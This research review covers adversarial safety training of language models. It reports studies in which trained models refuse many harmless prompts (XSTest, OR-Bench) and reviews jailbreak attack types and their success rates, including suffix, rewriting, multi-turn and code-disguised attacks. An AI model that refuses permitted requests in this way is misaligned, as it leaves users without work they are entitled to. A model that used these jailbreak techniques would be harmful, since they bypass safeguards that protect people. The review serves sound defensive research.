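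The table shows how the training affected harmless use. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and ARC has school science questions, divided into an easier and a harder set.

| Model and training | XSTest | MMLU | ARC, easier | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B**, original | 66.0% | 63.8% | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| Continuous | 46.4% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
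| Latent | 44.4% | 61.9% | 78.4% | 48.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2% | 63.6% | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 51.3% |
| Generated prompts only | 53.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 53.6% |
| Distributional | 46.4% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 52.1% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 74.8% | 78.9% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| Continuous | 54.4% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 60.7% |
| MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| Distributional | 46.4% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% |

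Hu and colleagues call the XSTest figure a compliance rate, so higher is better. It is almost certainly the share of the 250 safe prompts that the model answered, because every value is a multiple of 1/250. If so, the original Llama3-8B answered 165 of the safe prompts, and the version with continuous adversarial training answered 116. Hu and colleagues don't specify how they counted partial refusals.

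A drop of 49 prompts is far too large to be due to chance. But the continuous, latent, MixAT and distributional versions of Llama3-8B are within five prompts of each other, which is too close for the test to rank them. The high score for circuit breakers can't be fairly compared with the others, because Zou and colleagues put XSTest in the retain set, though it does show that a retain set can preserve a model's behavior on the examples it contains.

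Scores on knowledge tests changed much less. On Llama3-8B, MMLU fell by at most 2.6 points, and it did not fall under the distributional method. The clearest losses were on ARC, where Llama3-8B lost 3.1 and 4.5 points after latent training and Qwen2.5-14B lost 4.6 and 3.5 points after distributional training. There may be some general impairment, but it is small compared with the fall of 20 to 36 points in Qwen2.5-14B's XSTest score.

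MMLU and ARC scores are good evidence that a model keeps its knowledge after adversarial training, but they don't reliably show whether users can access it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026) points out that the benchmarks' questions are plain and rarely sensitive, so a model that refuses anything alarming can still answer them.

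The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that Llama3-8B still complied with 99.8% of benign requests after latent training, and concluded that the side effects were minimal. But when Hu and colleagues tested the version that Sheshadri's team had released, it answered only 44.4% of XSTest. GPT-4 had written the benign requests in the first test in the style of the harmful ones. The original model complied with all of these requests but refused a third of XSTest, so the first test left little room to detect over-refusal.

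The version trained only on generated prompts, without embedding shifts, lost 12.4 points on XSTest, compared with 19.6 for the full distributional method. This suggests that most of the extra refusals don't depend on the embedding shifts, though with 250 test prompts the gap between the two versions could be chance.

### Attacks outside the training

Hu and colleagues tested each version on 100 harmful behaviours with five types of attack. The attacker had many attempts at each behaviour, up to 1,000 for some types of attack, and one success was enough to count. The figures are therefore the share of behaviours the attacker could eventually obtain, which is much higher than the share of individual attempts that worked.

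| Model and training | Optimised suffix | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeated direct requests | Generated prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B**, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
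| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| Continuous | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Distributional | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

Some of the protection generalises to attacks not used in training. Continuous adversarial training trains only on embedding shifts, but it cut the success rate of random alterations on Llama3-8B from 99% to zero. Prompts generated by another language model, however, still succeeded against the four earlier defences on 77% to 94% of behaviours. A developer who had tested only the first four types of attack would have thought the model nearly secure.

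The distributional method cut this figure to 32%, but its training prompts came from the same kind of generator that the attack uses, so this result doesn't test it against an unfamiliar attack, as it does for the earlier defences. The version trained only on generated prompts resisted such prompts fairly well but failed on 88% of behaviours under random alterations, which shows how narrow the learning can be.

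After continuous adversarial training, Llama3-8B refused more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, yet generated prompts could still obtain 88% of the harmful behaviours. This pattern fits better with a model that refuses on surface cues, such as alarming words, which XSTest's safe prompts contain and a naturally worded harmful prompt may lack. A model that recognised harm well and had only lowered its threshold for refusing would probably have resisted more of the attacks. The evidence is only suggestive, because the attacker had many tries and each safe prompt was presumably tried once. Estimating sensitivity properly would also require the refusal rate on XSTest's harmful prompts, but Hu and colleagues report only the compliance rate.

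Developers can give up some of the robustness to make the model more helpful. Hu and colleagues varied the weight on the retain set and the number of attack steps. At every setting, the distributional method gave a better combination of XSTest compliance and resistance to generated prompts than the earlier methods. When its compliance was close to the original model's, it was still as robust as the earlier methods, but those were weak against this attack, protecting only 6% to 23% of behaviours.

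### Does wider training data help?

Hu and colleagues blame these failures on training data that cover too little of ordinary language, and support this with a theorem. Suppose the loss under attack never exceeds M in absolute value, and ε measures how far the generator's prompts differ from real ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Then the model's average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of its average loss on real ones. So if the generated prompts are realistic, training on them is nearly as good as training on real prompts. But the two averages can never differ by more than 2M anyway, so the bound is of little use unless ε is small, and the researchers don't estimate ε.

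Their experiments are more persuasive. When they raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success of generated-prompt attacks on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. XSTest compliance stayed at around 40% throughout, so the added robustness did not come from extra caution. (The main results give 32% for the same number of prompts. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the model in the main results was also somewhat less cautious.)

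The prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number. At equal XSTest compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour protected 78% of behaviours from generated-prompt attacks, while training on the 16 least effective protected 39%. Training on a single highly effective prompt per behaviour protected 46%.

These experiments all train and test on generated prompts, so they can't show how much the wider data help against other kinds of prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better check in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. They applied the distributional method to three models and scored the replies to seven types of attack for harmfulness, where 0 is harmless. On Llama3-8B, the average score fell from 29.8 to 3.3 for optimised suffixes and from 10.0 to 4.1 for requests in other languages, but only from 22.3 to 19.0 for attacks disguised as computer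 code. The other two models showed the same weakness, so the method still leaves large gaps in protection.

Chen and colleagues think that earlier methods fail on such attacks because they push the model towards only one style of harmful reply. Their version of latent training looks for many activation shifts at once and favours those that change the model's behaviour in different ways. Some of the shifts made the model produce role-play or code without being asked. The method brought the score for code-disguised attacks down to 8.3 on Llama3-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar shifts worked as well as training on all 512. Variety seems to matter more than volume here too, which supports the idea that training on a narrow range of attacks produces narrow defences.

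### Newer methods and over-refusal

Several methods from the second half of 2026 reportedly cause little over-refusal. Measured over-refusal is lower than with earlier methods, but the new methods still increase refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that each model refused. The prompts come from OR-Bench, a larger test of the same kind as XSTest. The last row uses a subset chosen because widely used models refuse it, so its figures can't be compared with the others.

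| Model | Tested by | Original | Latent training | Distributional | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Chen and colleagues | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Merzouk and colleagues | 53% | 99% | not tested | 66% |

With Chen and colleagues' method, the refusal rate on harmless prompts about doubled on two models and more than tripled on the third, from a very low start, although they describe the method as avoiding excessive refusals. The rate rose even though their training data included 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, separate from those in the test. General ability also declined. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over three tests of reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness fell from 79.4% to 76.8% with the new method, and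 to between 74.0% and 75.8% with the earlier ones.

Merzouk and colleagues used no harmful requests in their training. They took 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with them while an attack on its activations pushed it to agree. Jailbreaks then almost never succeeded against Qwen3-8B. The training might simply have made the model more likely to say no, so the researchers also measured over-refusal. It rose by 13 points, which they consider a real drawback. They argue that general reluctance can't explain the whole effect, because latent training reached similar safety with a refusal rate of 99%. Their inference is reasonable, but some of the protection may still come from reluctance.

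Their control experiments show that a model can have a low attack success rate and still be impaired. In the control versions, they reversed the desired answers, shuffled them at random, or used statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. These versions also learned to resist direct harmful requests, which succeeded at most 5% of the time. But by then they had lost much of their general ability, and the main version scored at least 19% higher than any of them on a short knowledge test.

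Another approach is to make the model's replies useless to the attacker when an attack succeeds. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to treat a vague or nonsensical reply as a less serious failure than a usable harmful one. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points, but the benchmarks included MMLU and similar tests, which don't detect over-refusal well.

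Attackers that adapted to the defence still often succeeded, but the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. Against Llama3-8B with ordinary circuit breakers, an adaptive attacker's success rate was 98.0% according to one automated judge and 12.7% according to another that checked for usable instructions. By the second judge's measure, adding the honeypot training raised the rate to 20.0% on Llama3-8B but lowered it from 44.4% to 8.3% on Qwen3-8B. Comparing attack success rates between studies that used different judges is therefore unreliable.

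Most of these methods teach a model not to answer harmful prompts, and rely on the retain set to keep it answering harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats over-refusal as a failure to resolve ambiguity. It trains a model to reason through the unsafe reading of a request without letting that reading determine the answer.

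## What safety training costs reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually make one by training a finished chat model further, which hardly changes the model's structure. Safety training afterwards can undo much of this work. In one 2025 experiment, training on 1,000 refusals halved a model's average score on mathematics and science tests. Later studies reduced the loss to a few points, and sometimes to nothing, mainly by taking the refusals from a different source.

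Most of these studies train models on plain harmful requests rather than attacks. They measure how much ability models lose from refusal training, which is only one part of adversarial training.

### The alignment tax before reasoning models

The term "alignment tax" goes back at least to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They measured the tax from prompting rather than training, using a long prompt that encouraged good behaviour. Small models lost some ability with the prompt, and large ones lost hardly any.

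In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how models' abilities changed after reinforcement learning based on crowdworkers' choices, some of them made while red-teaming. On seven tests of language and knowledge, small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'", meaning that their scores fell. Models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better than before the training when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. The researchers warned that studying only small models could mislead people about large ones.

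The comparison was with raw pre-trained models, which had never learned to follow instructions. The same training taught both helpfulness and harmlessness, so gains from learning to be helpful may have hidden a loss of skill from learning to be harmless.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training weakened reasoning even in models with 32 billion weights. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a Qwen chat model on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, going through the set five times. They compared two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every response has the same short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset from which they took 1,000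 examples, the responses begin with long reasoning.

The table shows accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). The last column shows the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
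| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated these answers, but it also more than cancelled the gains from reasoning training, leaving the average score below that of the original chat model. The seven-point loss from SafeChain is less certain, because nearly half of it comes from solving three fewer problems on AIME24, which has only 30.

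Huang and colleagues used no retain set, unlike most researchers who have trained models to resist jailbreaks. To find out whether the refusals or their brevity caused the damage, researchers would need to train a comparison model on equally short answers to harmless questions.

DeepSeek-32B and LIMO-32B, two other models built from the same chat model, fared differently. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's score by one point, or two questions out of 198, and reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. "Tax" is misleading in this last case because the model lost ability without becoming safer.

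### The disagreement over SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues created SafeChain in 2025 and reported that training on it made models safer and even improved their scores on some reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues presented their results as contradicting this. They suggested that the difference was partly because a DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, so the text may have been familiar to DeepSeek-32B and done less damage to its reasoning. But DeepSeek-32B's safety also improved less, so they argued that the trade-off between safety and reasoning remained.

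The two studies also used different data. The full SafeChain set has about 40,000 examples and includes harmless requests, while Huang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful ones.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) retested both datasets on seven smaller models using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives results for four of the models. Each cell shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests, then the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused. In the last column, each model wrote its own safety data.

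| Model | Original | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% / 5.2% | 40.6% / 83.6% | 39.9% / 0.0% | 44.0% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% / 0.8% | 74.3% / 32.0% | 73.9% / 2.0% | 77.2% / 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% / 0.4% | 78.0% / 37.6% | 78.7% / 1.2% | 78.4% / 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7% / 0.4% | 62.9% / 50.0% | 64.1% / 1.6% | 67.6% / 1.6% |

SafeChain's effect on reasoning depends on the model, so both sides could be right about it. Familiarity with DeepSeek's style doesn't predict the effect well, though. R1-Distill-8B, from the DeepSeek family, lost more than three points, while Qwen3-8B gained more than two. SafeChain also failed to make some models safer. On one set of harmful prompts, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were harmful rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Perhaps the model picked up DeepSeek's greater willingness to comply along with its style.

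DirectRefusal barely changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning, but it raised the model's refusal rate on safe prompts from 0.8% to 32%. The rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell only from 38.2% to 33.1%. The training seems to have made the model overestimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful, without impairing it generally, and the small drop in harmful answers does not seem to justify the added refusals.

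### Why unfamiliar text might do the damage

The leading explanation is that safety data written by another model pulls the trained model away from its own way of writing, and its habits of reasoning go too. Researchers measure this pull with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(π₀ ‖ π)  =  sum over replies y of  π₀(y | x) · log [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]
```

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is that probability after training. The divergence is zero if training leaves these probabilities unchanged, and it grows as replies that the original model often gave become rare.

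In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had kept its earlier abilities almost intact, while the one trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost much more.

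To find out why, the researchers trained a tiny network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many perfect solutions, some closer to the original network than others. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

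The training text affected forgetting more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct labels closest to what the tiny network already produced, supervised training caused even less. They concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from replies it generates during training.

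*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker correlation between forgetting and KL divergence (0.52, or about 27% of the variation). Neither study's main tasks were about safety, and the language models were small, so the studies make the explanation plausible but don't establish it for refusals.

Lee and colleagues proved a result that shows which part of the divergence a developer can avoid. Suppose a filter accepts only safe replies, and r is the distribution of accepted replies used for training. Then

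```
KL(r ‖ π₀)  =  −log α  +  KL(r ‖ π₀⁺)
```

where α is the share of the model's own replies that pass the filter, and π₀⁺ is the distribution of those that pass. The first term is unavoidable. If 90% of the model's replies to a prompt are already safe, it is about 0.11, and if only 1% are, it is about 4.6. The second term is zero when the training replies are the model's own safe replies, and positive when another model's replies follow a different distribution. (This is the divergence in the opposite direction from the first formula. In the digit experiment it predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.)

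### Safety data in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the loss, rewriting the same safety data in the model's own words should reduce it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three datasets in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to rephrase each thought and answer, discarded rambling results, and trained it on the rest, keeping the original text where rewriting failed. The figures are average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests.

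| Model | Safety data | Before | After original data | After rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal, and the smaller model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 99.5% when trained on the original data. But rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. It also replaces one fixed short thought with many varied ones, so familiarity is not the only thing that changed.

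Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the model's answers became less like the original model's. This is weak evidence for the explanation because they compared answers to mathematics problems, and a model that has become bad at mathematics will give different answers anyway. The results may also be noisy, because accuracy was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in another after training on what looks like the same 600 examples.

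In a cleaner comparison, Lee and colleagues told a model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and refusal, and later trained it on these with the instruction removed. For harmless requests, they recorded its ordinary replies. The training caused little or no loss of reasoning and few extra refusals, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 9.6%, a much larger drop than with either outside dataset.

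Two models of similar size, from different families, then wrote safety data for each other by the same method, and both lost reasoning ability after training on it. Qwen3-1.7B fell by 22.6 points, which would leave it at about 42%. The model that wrote its data scored 53.8%, so Qwen evidently did not just drop to that model's level. This is the best evidence here that unfamiliar text itself does harm.

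The same problem seems to affect models that reason about images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that training such a model on safety data from outside teachers made attacks less successful, but also made it refuse harmless requests more often and moved its outputs away from those of the original model.

### Lost knowledge or a lost habit

A model's score can fall because it has lost knowledge, because it now reasons too briefly to work out the answer, or because it refused the question, and each problem needs a different fix.

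Several results suggest that habits change more easily than knowledge. Xie and colleagues found that just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised s1.1-7B's rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. Ten examples can't teach a model what is harmful, so it must have learned that earlier. The same ten examples also made it refuse many safe prompts. The share it answered in XSTest fell from 100% to 51.8%, almost as low as after 1,000 examples. Reasoning accuracy, by contrast, fell as the amount of data grew, from 56.6% after 100 examples to 16.4% after 600.

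Lee and colleagues also directly tested whether training a model to refuse without thinking first impairs its reasoning. They trained R1-Distill-8B on its own responses, removing the reasoning from refusals but keeping it in replies to harmless requests. Its average reasoning score was 64.1%, compared with 67.6% when the refusals kept their reasoning. Because the model wrote both sets of training data, another model's style is unlikely to explain the loss. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may have disrupted the model's reasoning, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

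A model's score on a knowledge test can depend on how long it thinks as well as what it knows. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while its parent chat model scored 57.4%. The evaluation allowed only 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) for the thought and answer together, and a model that thinks at length can run out. This is a likelier cause of the gap than lost knowledge, since reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of what the model knew.

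The drop in accuracy on easy problems is harder to explain. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B solved 26.6% of primary-school arithmetic problems, down from 81.0% and below the chat model's 60.4%. Losing long reasoning alone should not make it worse than a chat model. It may have stopped writing out its steps altogether, or it may have refused some of the problems.

Researchers could separate these explanations by checking the failed answers for refusals and comparing the length of the model's thoughts before and after training. They could also prompt it to reason at length by starting its answer with the opening lines of a long solution. If accuracy returned, the model still had the knowledge but had lost the habit of working through problems. As a further test, researchers could briefly train it on reasoning problems from other subjects, which could restore the habit but not missing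 facts. If the model still failed, and also did worse on factual questions that need no working, it would probably have lost knowledge. Rewritten data can't settle this, because it prevents the loss that researchers would need to examine.

### When the training includes jailbreaks

Two of the 2026 studies did train on attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them. In the supervised version, a model learned to answer each jailbreak with the refusal it had already given to the plain request. In the on-policy version, the model wrote its own reply to the jailbreak, and a frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, calculated how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. Training then moved the model's probabilities closer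 to the copy's.

The supervised version reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The on-policy version preserved much more of the model's ability. When tested on behaviours left out of training, it also resisted about 99% of attacks from a model trained specifically to break it. Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for the supervised version under this attack, so it is unclear how much the two versions differ in robustness.

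In both versions, the model itself supplied the training signal, so writing the data in the model's own words doesn't always prevent the collapse. A model may naturally refuse a plain request but be very unlikely to refuse after a jailbreak that usually works. Over-refusal probably explains part of the collapse, since Han and colleagues observed much more of it in the supervised version of gpt-oss-20b. But it can't explain all of it. When they trained the same model to ignore a user's wrong hints on exam questions, a task that involves no refusals, the supervised version lost 15 to 35 points on the three tests, while the on-policy version stayed within about seven points of its original scores.

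Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on harmful requests, including jailbreaks, mixed with mathematics, programming and general problems. They describe the rewards as "verifiable", but GPT-4o graded the safety ones, whereas Wang and colleagues reserve the word for simple fixed checks such as running a program. When a safety update would have worked against the reasoning update, the method removed the conflicting part:

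```
new safety update  =  g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] · g_r
```

Here g_s and g_r are the directions in which the safety and reasoning examples would move the weights. If they agree, their product is positive and the method changes nothing. The method is guaranteed to prevent conflict only when the steps are very small.

A 7-billion-weight model's average score on mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while a 14-billion-weight model's rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU. The special update contributed little. The 7-billion-weight model scored 93.1% on MATH500 with both the update and the mixed-in reasoning problems, and 90.6% when either was removed.

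Over-refusal changed far more. The original 7-billion-weight model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. After training, it refused 47.7% if the training included no harmless examples and 22.3% if it did. The reported ability scores seem to belong to the version trained without harmless examples, because the safety results reported with them match that version's. It therefore seems to have kept nearly all of its ability in mathematics and programming while refusing many more harmless requests.

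These results make general impairment look avoidable, at least on the tests used. They also show that a fall in ability after adversarial training need not come from the attacks, since training a model to refuse plain requests can cause a larger fall. But the formula that Lee and colleagues proved gives a reason to expect training on attacks to impair models more. Adversarial training selects prompts on which the model usually fails, so α is low and the unavoidable part of the divergence is high. Measuring the extra impairment would require training one copy of a model on plain requests and another on jailbreaks, with the same method and the same harmless examples.

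## Training against opponents that adapt

In most of the jailbreak and refusal studies, researchers chose the kind of attack in advance. The opponent can also be a model that is also learning and changes its tactics when the old ones stop working. Such training has produced both broad and narrow gains. Language models that played simple games against themselves became better at mathematics. Go programs learned to beat every attacker they had trained against, but then lost to new ones.

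### Difficulty that follows the learner

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences in reward. Suppose a game pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the learner wins with probability p. The variance of its reward is

4p(1 − p)

A learner gets no training signal if it always wins or always loses, because every game then gets the same score and nothing separates good moves from bad ones. The signal is largest when the learner wins half its games. A fixed opponent is therefore most useful while it is about as strong as the learner, and the learner can overfit to it, as it can to a fixed set of attacks. In self-play, the win rate stays near half. Wallace and colleagues saw difficulty rise in this way when they trained GPT-Red. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later, while the defenders' resistance to held-out prompt injections rose almost steadily.

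Earlier researchers applied the same idea to an agent's surroundings. If an adversary designs mazes and earns a reward whenever the agent fails, it can wall off the exit. PAIRED, a 2020 method by Dennis and colleagues, avoids this by sending a second agent through each maze. The adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the learner's, a quantity called regret. An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing because both agents fail, so it has to build mazes that the second agent can solve but the learner fails. Dennis and colleagues reported that agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a later method, MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and the opponent together.

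### One model as attacker and defender

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. Each round starts from a request, and half of these requests are harmful. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious while keeping the original intent. It then replies as the defender. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's score for the exchange is the opposite of the defender's, so the attacker can also earn points by provoking a refusal of a harmless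 request.

The researchers prove that, in a simpler version of this game where a refusal always scores zero, every reply at a Nash equilibrium is safe according to the judge. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, so its average score there is at least zero. If any prompt drew a reply with a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

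But a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests that nobody should answer, the defender can't do better than refuse, and the attacker gains nothing by sending other requests because every refusal scores zero. The theorem therefore guarantees safety but not usefulness. Usefulness depends on the harmless requests and the penalty for refusing them.

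The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-14B. "Fixed attacks" means the model trained only as a defender, on an unchanging set of attacks. "Ordinary data" means the training also included the original model's replies to harmless requests. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4o's.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest safe prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
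|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary data | 50.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary data | 37.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model resist more jailbreaks than training on fixed attacks did, but it also made the model refuse slightly more disguised harmless requests. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much of the difference is skill. Here d′ measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures how reluctant it is to refuse. If every failed jailbreak counts as a refusal, the original model has a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 1.53. With ordinary data, d′ rises to 2.24 after fixed attacks and 2.19 after self-play, while c falls to 1.13 and 0.77. Both kinds of training apparently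 made the model better at telling the requests apart, and the extra resistance from self-play came from a greater readiness to refuse. This conclusion is tentative because refusal rates of 1% to 3% are hard to measure precisely. Without ordinary data, d′ is higher after self-play (2.30) than after fixed attacks (2.08).

XSTest compliance rose slightly, whereas the jailbreak training described earlier usually lowered it. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data, because Self-RedTeam's harmless requests, like XSTest's safe prompts, resemble harmful ones.

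The ordinary data affected conversational ability more than the choice of opponent did. Without that data, the AlpacaEval score fell by about 40% under both kinds of training. Self-play without private reasoning was an exception, at 37.7%. However, on Llama 3.1-8B, a version without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests.

With the full method, the three Qwen models kept or improved their AlpacaEval scores, by up to 4.5% in relative terms. Llama 3.1-8B's score fell by 13.5%, from 24.7% to 21.4%, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues call modest. Jailbreak success also fell more for Llama than for any Qwen model, from 67.5% to 21.4%, and Llama answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.4%. Larger changes in safety behaviour may lower AlpacaEval scores more.

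The defence generalised only partly to attackers it wasn't trained against. On Qwen2.5-14B, an attacker that repeatedly rewrites its prompt succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%, but one that plans over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Each training game has only one request and one reply, which may explain why the defence is weak against attacks spread over several messages. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, reports that its defence outperformed others most clearly when attacks were in readable language, the kind it was mainly designed to stop.

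### From games to mathematics

Adversarial play can improve abilities unrelated to attacks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The only reward was the result of each game. For comparison, other copies of the models learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in training.

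| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains were 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models, but only 1.4 to 2 points for the two that had already been post-trained. Part of the base models' gain may therefore come from habits that any post-training would teach, such as writing out reasoning and finishing with a clear answer. The game results are consistent with this. A base model trained on all three games won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash over six games, while an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%.

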